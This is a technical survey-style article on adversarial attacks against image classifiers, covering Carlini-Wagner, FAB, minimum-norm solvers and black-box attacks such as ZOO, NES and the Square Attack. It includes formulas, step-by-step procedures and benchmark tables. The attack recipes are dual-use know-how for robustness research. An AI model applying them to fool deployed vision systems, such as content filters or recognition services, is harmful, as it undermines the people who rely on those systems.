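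Doldo and colleagues also dispute the advantage of Auto-PGD. On five of seven CIFAR models, PGD with a fixed step of $\epsilon/4$ left fewer images correctly classified than Auto-PGD did with the same limit of 500 iterations. PGD led by 7 to 12 points on four of the seven models. On the other three, the attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and Auto-PGD was ahead on two.

The large gaps are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's results, where the averages differed by less than a point in the other direction. Both attacks increased the same loss using the same kind of gradient, so a difference of 11 points may come more from the software setup than from the step rule. Until someone explains the difference, running both attacks is safer, and early stopping makes this practical.

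Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, go back to the sign itself. They observe that the sign of a gradient entry is the entry divided by its own magnitude:

$$\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^2}}.$$

Seen this way, PGD is ordinary projected gradient descent with a separate step size for each pixel that depends only on the current gradient. As the gradient shrinks, dividing it by its absolute value cancels the shrinkage exactly, so the steps don't get shorter. Dividing instead by the root mean square of all the gradients so far keeps the earlier, larger gradients in the denominator, so the steps do get shorter near a maximum. Adding a factor that shrinks over the iterations gives AdaGrad, an optimiser from machine learning.

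Tao and colleagues' own attack, AdaMI, adds momentum and scales each pixel by a running average of the squared momentum instead of the squared gradient. They prove that it converges at the optimal rate on convex problems, which the sign-based methods do not. Because an attacker maximises the loss, the proof would require the loss to be concave in the input. A deep network's loss is not concave, so the proof does not apply to real attacks. They also report that, in experiments, AdaMI's perturbations fool other networks more often. This helps an attacker who cannot see the target model, but it does not show that AdaMI finds a higher loss on a model whose gradients are available.

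Recent papers still use the established methods. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a study of how to update the weights during adversarial training, generates its perturbations with Auto-PGD and keeps the sign step for $\ell_\infty$ and the normalised gradient for $\ell_2$. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) uses plain PGD with 20 steps of $0.25\,\epsilon$ from one uniformly random start. It deliberately uses a single run per image because its aim is to study the path that PGD follows rather than to find the worst case.

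## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change?

Unlike FGSM, BIM and PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack has no budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model answer with a chosen wrong class $t$. Szegedy's group posed this problem in 2013 for the $\ell_2$ distance:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the model answers } t \text{ on } x+\delta, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

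The yes-or-no condition gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Szegedy's group replaced it with a penalty,

$$\min_\delta\; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \mathrm{CE}_t(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_t = -\log p_t$ is the cross-entropy for the target class. They solved this for many values of $c$ with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and kept the closest adversarial example.

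Carlini and Wagner kept the plan in 2016 and changed most of the parts. They put the constant on the other term,

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta),$$

and required only that $f$ be zero or negative exactly when the model answers $t$. They treat only targeted attacks. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the closest result.

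### What the constant c does

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of $c$. Suppose the perturbation is a single number $\delta$, the true class leads the target by 4 logits, and each unit of $\delta$ cuts the lead by 2. The smallest successful change is 2. With $f = \max(4-2\delta,\,0)$, the attack minimises

$$\delta^2 + c\,\max(4-2\delta,\;0).$$

For $c$ below 2, the minimum lies at $\delta = c$, so $c = 1$ gives a change of 1, which is too small to reach the boundary. At $c = 2$ the minimum reaches the boundary. It stays there for any larger $c$, because beyond the boundary the penalty is zero and only the distance term is left.

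In this example, any sufficiently large $c$ gives the right answer. On a deep network, a large $c$ can make the descent settle in a poor local minimum, because the first steps follow the steepest decrease in $f$ and distance barely affects them. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. They chose the smallest $c$ that succeeds, which gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

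### Seven objectives

Many functions meet the requirement on $f$, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven, each with three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. They used 1,000 random MNIST instances, 20 rounds of search over $c$ and 10,000 optimiser steps per round. The table gives the mean $\ell_2$ distortion of successful attacks with randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets. Softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, is a smooth version of $\max(u,0)$.

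| Objective | Tanh substitution | Clipping inside $f$ | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Difference of probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Softplus of that difference | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of $p_t$ below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Another logarithm of $p_t$ | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
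| Difference of logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Softplus of that difference | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The difference of logits, $\max_{i\ne t} z_i - z_t$ with negative values set to zero, performed best. The second row has a lower average, 3.22, but it includes only the 44% of attacks that succeeded, presumably the easier ones. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but in their results it was the worst only among the four objectives that always succeeded. The other three often found no adversarial example. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10.

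In Carlini and Wagner's explanation, the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. (A correlation of 0.9 still allows the many small bends that Sotoudeh and Thakur later counted.) The softmax turns this rise into an S-shaped curve for the target's probability, nearly flat at the original and steep near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. The constant $c$ has to be about a million to get the search moving, but near the boundary a value that large outweighs the distance term, so no single $c$ suits both ends of the path. The logit difference has a similar slope along the whole path, so one $c$ can balance the two terms throughout.

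This account fits an objective built directly on $p_t$ but fits cross-entropy less well, although Carlini and Wagner apply it to both. When the model is nearly certain of the true class $y$, the gradient of $-\log p_t$ is close to $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_t$, the gradient of the logit difference, so it is not tiny at the start. The paper's formulas don't make clear what they ran. The cross-entropy formula has a sign that would push the model away from the target, and the "other logarithm" takes the log of a number that is never positive.

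Another drawback of cross-entropy is that it keeps falling after the target class has taken the lead, so minimizing it can make the change larger than necessary. In the one-dimensional example with two classes and $c = 10$, the minimum of $\delta^2 + c\log(1+e^{4-2\delta})$ is at about $\delta = 2.54$, whereas the clipped logit difference gives the boundary value, $\delta = 2$. Cross-entropy gives 2 only if $c$ is exactly 4. It therefore depends much more on finding $c$ precisely, which may explain part of the gap in the table.

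### Keeping every pixel valid

Carlini and Wagner warn that projection, as in PGD, can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because clipping moves the point without updating the stored momentum. Clipping inside $f$ avoids this, but gradient descent can then get stuck. If a step pushes a pixel value well above 1, small changes to it no longer affect $f$, so the derivative is zero and gives no indication that lowering the value would help.

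The third method replaces the pixel values with new variables $w_i$ that can take any value:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac12\left(\tanh w_i + 1\right).$$

The function $\tanh$ lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can ignore the limits. The pixel value is 0.5 for $w_i = 0$, 0.88 for $w_i = 1$ and 0.998 for $w_i = 3$. However, pixels near black or white change little as $w_i$ changes. The derivative of the pixel value $x'$ with respect to $w_i$ is $2x'(1-x')$, which is 0.5 at mid-grey and about 0.02 at $x' = 0.99$. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w_i$, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the scale very slightly.

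With the logit difference, projection found slightly closer examples than the substitution, which has become the attack's best-known feature. The distances were 3.41 against 3.47 for random targets and 5.89 against 6.03 for the hardest target on each image. Clipping inside $f$ was clearly worse than both. The substitution does allow a free choice of optimiser. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which sets a separate step for each variable from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, gave equally good results but took longer.

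### The complete ℓ2 attack

Put together, the attack searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$\left\|\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c\, f\!\left(\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)\right),$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

It runs as follows.

1. Choose a target class $t$ and a first value of $c$.
2. Set $w$ so that it reproduces the original image, or a random point near it.
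3. Minimise the objective with Adam.
4. If the result fools the model, lower $c$. If not, raise it. Repeat from step 2, narrowing the range of $c$ by binary search.
5. Take the closest successful image and round its pixel values to whole levels.

The attack uses random starting points for the same purpose as PGD's restarts. Once it has found an adversarial example at distance $r$, it draws new starting points from the ball of radius $r$ around the original input.

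Rounding matters more for this attack than for FGSM because the perturbations are so small. For the easiest target on each CIFAR-10 image, the mean $\ell_2$ distortion was 0.17. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, that changes each value by about 0.8 of a level, so rounding can easily undo part of the change. When it does, Carlini and Wagner repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests.

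The parameter $\kappa$ sets how confidently the model must be wrong. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty vanishes once the target class's logit equals the highest other logit, so the attack ends near the decision boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, the penalty keeps favoring a larger lead until the target is ahead by 20 logits, when its odds against the strongest other class are about 500 million to one. A lead that large requires a larger perturbation, so an attacker who wants the smallest change leaves $\kappa$ at zero.

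A large $\kappa$ is useful when the attacker wants to fool a different model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the data, and tested adversarial examples made for one network on the other. The success rate rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Full transfer to a network with defensive distillation, the defence they set out to break, required a $\kappa$ of 40.

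### Why the ℓ∞ norm needs a different penalty

Replacing the $\ell_2$ term with $\|\delta\|_\infty$ does not work, because that norm penalizes only the largest entry of $\delta$. Suppose two entries, 0.50 and 0.49, both help to fool the model. The distance term reduces the 0.50, while $f$ pushes the 0.49 up. The second entry is now the largest, so the next step reverses both changes. Gradient descent can oscillate like this without reducing the maximum.

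Carlini and Wagner penalise every entry above a threshold $\tau$ instead:

$$\min_\delta\; c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max\{|\delta_i| - \tau,\; 0\}.$$

(The paper's printed formula omits the absolute value, which would leave negative changes unpenalised.) The penalty now applies to all the large entries at once, so reducing one no longer allows another to grow. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, the full pixel range. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every entry below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get every entry below the threshold. Bringing $\tau$ from 1 down to 0.16 takes 18 such reductions. The attack starts with a very small $c$ and doubles $c$ until it succeeds.

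The $\ell_0$ version, which counts changed pixels, runs the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly and each time freezes the pixel whose change contributed least to fooling the model. It stops when the $\ell_2$ attack fails with the remaining pixels, and keeps the last set of pixels that worked.

### Tests against the earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images that an Inception v3 network classified correctly. The networks in this comparison had no defence. FGSM and the iterative method (BIM, aimed at a target) need a budget $\epsilon$, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest value at which each succeeded. The table gives the mean $\ell_\infty$ distortion of the successful attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the success rate.

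| Attack | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target | ImageNet, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| Iterative method | 0.19 (100%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

FGSM does much worse than the other two methods, and the gap is larger than the means suggest, because its mean of 0.26 on MNIST leaves out the 58% of cases where no budget worked. The iterative method comes close to the Carlini-Wagner attack and beats it for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, which contradicts the paper's summary that the new attacks are never worse. Without a target, all three methods needed an average change of only 0.004 on ImageNet, about one intensity level. Carlini and Wagner describe their $\ell_\infty$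 attack as comparable in quality to earlier work, with a higher success rate.

The gains are larger under $\ell_2$. There the rival was DeepFool, a 2015 method that treats the network as linear, jumps to where the nearest decision boundary would then be, and repeats until the answer changes. Its mean distortion was 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, against 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The comparison is somewhat generous to the newer attack, which tried every wrong class (a sample of 100 on ImageNet) and kept the closest result, while DeepFool chose its own direction. (For random targets on MNIST the $\ell_2$ attack averaged 1.76, yet the comparison of objectives gives 3.47. The earlier figures are probably squared distances.)

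*AttackBench*, a later benchmark, also found that the Carlini-Wagner attack does better under the $\ell_2$ norm than under $\ell_\infty$. It scores an attack 100 if it matches, on every image, the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, five implementations of the $\ell_2$ attack scored between 65.3 and 96.0, and the best attack of any kind scored 98.9. Two implementations of the $\ell_\infty$ attack scored 61.0 and 42.3, while BIM scored 98.4. The benchmark allows 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and cuts the Carlini-Wagner attack's default number of steps to fit, so these scores may understate what the attack could do with more time.

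### Two attacks called CW

Many papers shorten Carlini-Wagner to "CW", which can mean either the full attack or PGD with the logit difference in place of cross-entropy. The full attack includes the distance term and the search over $c$, and it returns a distance for each image. *AttackBench* classes CW as a minimum-norm attack and also credits it with the logit-difference loss that other attacks have borrowed. Mądry and colleagues use "CW" for PGD runs with that loss.

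Inside PGD the distance term is unnecessary, because projection already keeps the perturbation within $\epsilon$, and $c$ goes with it. In the untargeted case, what remains is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \min\{m(x+\delta, y),\; \kappa\},$$

where $m$ is the margin. The role of $\kappa$ changes as well. Once the margin reaches $\kappa$ the gradient is zero, so a small $\kappa$ merely ends the search early and a large one has no cost in distance.

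Readers who confuse the full Carlini-Wagner attack with PGD using the CW loss can draw badly wrong conclusions. The full attack has no budget and succeeded on every image in the original tests, so a 100% success rate doesn't measure robustness unless the distances are also known. PGD with the CW loss at 8/255 searches a fixed ball, so a 45% success rate measures robustness within that ball. If a table labels both results "robust accuracy under CW", the same model scores 0% in one row and 55% in the other. The norms usually differ too, since most people run the full attack under $\ell_2$ and the PGD version under $\ell_\infty$. Readers may also see that a defence withstood "CW" and assume it survived the long search over $c$, when it faced only a short PGD run. The safest way to tell which attack a paper used is to check whether it states an $\epsilon$.

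### FAB: following the boundary

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, proposed an attack that needs no budget, no constant $c$ and no step size. FAB, as they named it, starts from DeepFool's idea of treating the network as linear around the current point. For each wrong class $l$ it estimates the distance to the boundary between $l$ and the true class $y$:

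$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_l - \nabla z_y\|_q}.$$

The denominator uses the dual norm, which is $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Suppose one class trails by 3 logits and its gradient difference has an $\ell_1$ norm of 100, while another trails by 5 logits with a norm of 250. The estimated distances to their boundaries are 0.03 and 0.02, so FAB moves toward the second class even though it trails by more logits.

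DeepFool would now jump from its current point to that boundary, and nothing would draw it back towards the original image. FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The projection from the original image is the better guess at the smallest perturbation if the linear estimate still holds that far away. FAB gives this projection less weight as the current point gets close to the boundary, where a local estimate is more reliable. FAB also overshoots slightly to make sure it crosses the boundary.

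After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so it tracks the boundary while getting closer to the original. It finishes with three interpolation steps between the best adversarial example and the original. Further runs can start from random points near the original.

Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change the model's predictions or FAB's output, because the numerator and denominator of $d_l$ grow by the same factor. The same change can make the gradient vanish for PGD with cross-entropy. The Carlini-Wagner objective grows with the logits, but a $c$ one hundredth as large cancels the effect, provided the search reaches a value that small.

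Croce and Hein concluded that FAB is robust to gradient masking because it is invariant to scale and has no step size. *AttackBench* found a counterexample. On a CIFAR-10 model whose defence obscures its gradients, two implementations of FAB scored below 1 out of 100 under $\ell_\infty$ and a third scored 4.3, while Auto-PGD reached 95.8. Invariance to scale helps when a model's gradients are too small but not when they point the wrong way, because FAB estimates the boundary entirely from them. On the undefended network FAB scored 97.7, and Croce and Hein later made it one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

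### Faster minimum-norm attacks

Most later work removes the outer search over $c$, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has to run a full optimisation for each value it tries. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, separated the two goals that $c$ balances, causing a misclassification and keeping the perturbation small. Their attack, DDN, uses the gradient only for the direction of the perturbation and sets its length by a separate rule, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. DDN matched the best $\ell_2$ results of its time in as few as 100 iterations, and it came first under $\ell_2$ in *AttackBench* on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

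DDN works only for $\ell_2$. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended its principle to $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ with an attack called FMN. Like PGD, FMN raises the model's confidence in a wrong answer inside a ball, but it changes the ball's radius during the run to keep the current point near the decision boundary. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN finds smaller perturbations and converges faster than earlier attacks under the three added norms, and that its results are similar to the best under $\ell_2$.

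Other attacks keep the penalty and adjust its weight during the search. ALMA does this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for constrained problems that raises the weight while the constraint is violated. PDPGD updates the perturbation and the weight together, and handles the distance term in a separate step suited to non-smooth norms. The $\ell_0$ norm counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation.

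By July 2026 the Carlini-Wagner attack was no longer among the leading attacks. Scionis and colleagues evaluated seven minimum-norm solvers, including DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDPGD and σ-zero, but neither the Carlini-Wagner attack nor FAB. They added a new one, APGDmin, which turns Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack. It sets its first radius using a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like FAB's. It then shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success, and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and at a checkpoint the attack resumes from the best adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss.

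Scionis and colleagues then chose combinations of these solvers on 17 models and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others, allowing 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Across the whole range of perturbation budgets, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models under $\ell_2$ and on 10 under $\ell_\infty$. At the single standard budget, they matched or beat it on all 13 under $\ell_2$, lowering measured robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Under $\ell_\infty$ they matched or beat it on only 5, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. An evaluator who cares only about $\ell_\infty$ accuracy at 8/255 therefore gains little from switching. Every solver in the pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot faithfully test a model whose gradients are hidden.

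## How does the Square Attack search without gradients?

An attacker who receives only class scores cannot backpropagate through the model. Before the Square Attack, attackers usually estimated the gradient from the scores and used that estimate in an ordinary white-box attack. The Square Attack instead makes a large random change to the image, checks the new scores, and keeps the change if the model does worse.

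### Estimating the gradient from scores

Many services return probabilities instead of logits. This is no obstacle, because the softmax denominator cancels when the attacker takes logarithms:

$$\log p_i - \log p_y = z_i - z_y.$$

The attacker can therefore compute the margin exactly from the probabilities, apart from rounding. When Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) removed the logarithm from their own score-based attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, the average number of queries on a CIFAR-10 model rose from 107 to 579.

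Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, turned the Carlini-Wagner attack into a score-based attack this way. They replaced each entry of the gradient with a finite difference,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x - h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where $f$ is the loss, $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th colour value and $h$ is 0.0001. Each entry costs two queries. The Inception v3 network takes images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 colour values, so one full gradient costs 536,406 queries. A white-box attacker gets it from one forward and one backward pass. Ten steps of BIM would take more than five million queries.

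ZOO avoids most of this work by updating a random batch of 128 values at a time instead of computing a full gradient. On large images, it searches for a small perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarges it to image size, then moves to a finer resolution when progress stalls. It also concentrates on the regions where the perturbation has already changed most.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), adds random noise $u_i$ to the image, then subtracts the same noise, and compares the scores:

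$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i.$$

Here $F$ is the probability of the target class and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. PGD then steps in the direction of the sign of $\hat g$. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, NES succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Random directions make better use of each query, but the number of queries needed still grows with the size of the image. Each pair of queries measures the slope of the loss in only one direction, while the gradient has $d$ unknown entries. When the number of random directions $n$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For 100 directions on Inception v3 this is 0.02, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. An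 image with four times as many pixels needs four times as many queries for the same accuracy.

An attack can succeed with a very poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the colour values and random signs for the rest. One step of size 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. They also proved that NES comes close to the best possible estimate for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, so any large improvement has to come from prior knowledge. Their attack, Bandits, uses the fact that gradients at successive steps are very similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, and so are the gradient entries of neighbouring pixels. On Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries, Bandits reduced the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% and the average number of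 queries from 1,735 to 1,117.

These methods have the same weaknesses as the gradient they estimate. If the loss is flat around the image, the finite differences are close to zero, and if the true gradient points the wrong way, a more accurate estimate doesn't help. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) points out that random search also depends on the difference between two scores. But the Square Attack makes much larger changes to the image. ZOO's $h$ of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one intensity level, so a service that accepts only 8-bit images would round it away. With a budget of 0.05, the Square Attack can change a colour value by 25 levels at once. A change that large can cross a flat or jagged stretch of the loss, which is why the attack can succeed on models whose gradients mislead PGD.

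### The ℓ∞ attack line by line

Random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s, tries a random change to the best point so far and keeps the change only if it helps. Andriushchenko and colleagues added a particular way of drawing the changes. For an image of $w \times w$ pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ version of the attack works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel (red, green and blue), add either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, and clip to the valid range.
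2. Query the model and compute the margin. Stop if it is positive.
3. Look up the current side length $h$ in a fixed schedule.
4. Pick a random position for an $h \times h$ square inside the image.
5. For each colour channel, pick $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
6. Project the result, by clipping every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the valid range.
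7. Query the model. If the margin has risen, keep the new image. Otherwise, return to the previous one.
8. Go back to step 3 until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

The change in step 5 is $2\epsilon$ because every colour value is at one of its two limits. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the original value is 120, so the limits are 112 and 128. Adding 16 raises a value of 112 to 128. It raises a value of 128 to 144, which clipping returns to 128. The perturbation therefore has the same sign throughout the square in each channel, whatever was there before. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so a bad early choice can be reversed.

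Each square's side length $h$ is the whole number closest to $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$, where $p$ is the share of the image that the square covers and $w$ is the image's width in pixels. On ImageNet, $p$ starts at 0.05 and, in a run of 10,000 iterations, halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On a 299-pixel-wide image, the side therefore shrinks from 67 pixels to 47, 33, 24, 17, 12, 8, 6 and 4. Like the shrinking steps of Auto-PGD, this moves the search from coarse changes to fine ones, but the Square Attack follows its schedule whether or not it is making progress.

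The attack uses the scores only to check whether the margin has risen, so multiplying all the logits by a fixed positive number would not change its decisions.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with the cross-entropy for the target class. The margin compares the target with the highest-scoring other class, which can change from one step to the next. They suspect that the changes made against different competing classes then tend to cancel.

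### Why search only the corners of the ball?

A perturbation with every entry set to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ is at a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, except where clipping to the valid range changes an entry. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) justified searching the corners by noting that if the loss were linear, some corner would always attain the maximum, and FGSM would find one. They also ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and found that most entries of the perturbation ended at a limit of their allowed range.

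The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because PGD's sign steps themselves push entries towards the limits. A curved loss can also have its maximum inside the ball. The restriction is therefore a heuristic, but it is useful because it reduces each colour value from a continuous range to two choices and makes every attempt use the full budget.

There are still $2^d$ corners, far too many to check. Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious attack divides the image into large blocks, greedily chooses a sign for each, and then splits the blocks into smaller ones. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which starts with a random sign for every value. It flips all the signs and keeps the flip if the loss rises, then does the same for each half of the values, each quarter, and so on. If finite differences approximate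 the slope well, a complete pass is at least as effective as FGSM. That guarantee requires about a million queries for Inception v3, but the attack usually succeeds long before then.

Both attacks divide the image in a fixed way. The Square Attack can put a square anywhere, so the perturbation's boundaries can gradually fit whatever pattern the model is sensitive to.

### Why squares?

The Square Attack uses square perturbations because of how convolutional networks process images. Their first layer slides small filters over the image, and each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. A perturbation that covers only part of that area can influence only part of the sum. An attacker who does not know the weights should therefore choose the shape that completely covers the filter in the most positions, which for a given number of pixels is a square.

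An $s \times s$ filter fits inside an $a \times b$ rectangle in $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ positions. For a 3 × 3 filter and 100 changed pixels, a 10 × 10 square allows 64 positions, a 5 × 20 rectangle allows 54, and a 2 × 50 strip allows none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given area, a square or the shape closest to one allows the most positions.

The proof concerns the largest possible change in the first layer's output, and the actual change can be smaller. Many filters detect edges, and if such a filter's weights sum to zero in each colour channel, a square with a single sign per channel changes only the outputs along its border. The proof also doesn't cover how the change affects later layers.

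Another reason to use one sign per channel is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, a regularity that Bandits also uses. Suppose the gradient is the same at all 400 pixels of a 20 × 20 square. With one shared sign, the 400 small effects add up, whereas with independent signs most of them cancel and the total is typically about 20 times the effect of a single pixel. The shared sign is wrong half the time, but the attack then discards the square, having used only one query.

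### Moving perturbation around in the ℓ2 version

Under an $\ell_2$ limit, changing one square affects how much the rest of the image can change, because all the changes share one budget. The $\ell_2$ version therefore picks two random windows of the same size, $W_1$ and $W_2$, removes the perturbation from $W_2$, and uses the freed budget for a larger perturbation in $W_1$.

Suppose the two windows do not overlap. In a given colour channel, let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the current perturbation inside $W_1$ and $W_2$. The length available for the first window is then

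$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + u^2/c},$$

where $c$ is the number of channels and $u^2$ is the part of the squared budget $\epsilon^2$ that earlier clipping to the valid range left free. With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.8$ and $u = 0$, the first window ends up with a length of 1.0. The total length is again $\epsilon$ before the new image is clipped.

The attack mixes the first window's existing perturbation with a pattern that has two peaks of opposite sign and fades away from them, then scales the mixture to the available length. This imitates typical $\ell_2$ perturbations, which change a few places strongly and the rest only slightly. The search starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns. On ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, giving each value in the pattern a random sign raised the average number of queries from 616 to 1,050. Other starting points raised it only to between 655 and 696.

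### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a form of random search converges. Let $g$ be the quantity that the search tries to lower, here minus the margin, and let $\delta_t$ be the random change at step $t$. The proof assumes the following:

- The gradient of $g$ changes gradually, at a rate of at most $L$.
- The search has no constraints, so it never projects.
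- The changes average to zero, and their expected squared length is at most $C\gamma_t^2$, where $\gamma_t$ is the step size.
- For every direction $v$, the expected overlap $\mathbb{E}|\langle\delta_t, v\rangle|$ is at least $\tilde C\gamma_t\|v\|_2$.

The last condition means that, whichever way the gradient points, random changes have a reasonable chance of making progress along it. With step sizes $\gamma_t = \gamma/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps,

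$$\min_{t \le T}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1}) + \frac{\gamma^2 C L}{2}\right).$$

If $g$ is bounded below, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of steps quadruples. The search therefore reaches points where the gradient is small. Such a point may be only a local maximum of the margin, and on a flat stretch of the loss the gradient is already small before the search takes a step.

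The final $\ell_\infty$ attack does not satisfy the last condition. Take a direction $v$ that alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard. A 2 × 2 square with one sign covers two entries of each kind, so its overlap with $v$ is exactly zero. (The paper prints the exponent of −1 as the product of the row and column numbers, which does not cancel. Their sum does.)

The condition does hold for a variant that draws a separate sign for every value in the square, but this variant is slower in practice. Even then, the theorem leaves out projection and does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients change abruptly. It also requires the changes to become smaller as the planned run gets longer, but a square that changes values by $2\epsilon$ must cover at least one pixel, so its changes cannot keep shrinking. Experiments support the final attack better than the theorem does.

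### Which parts of the design matter?

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time and tested each version on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, at $\epsilon = 0.05$. Within 10,000 queries, all the versions below fooled the model on every image it had originally classified correctly, so they differ only in how many queries they needed.

| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
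|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Random pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
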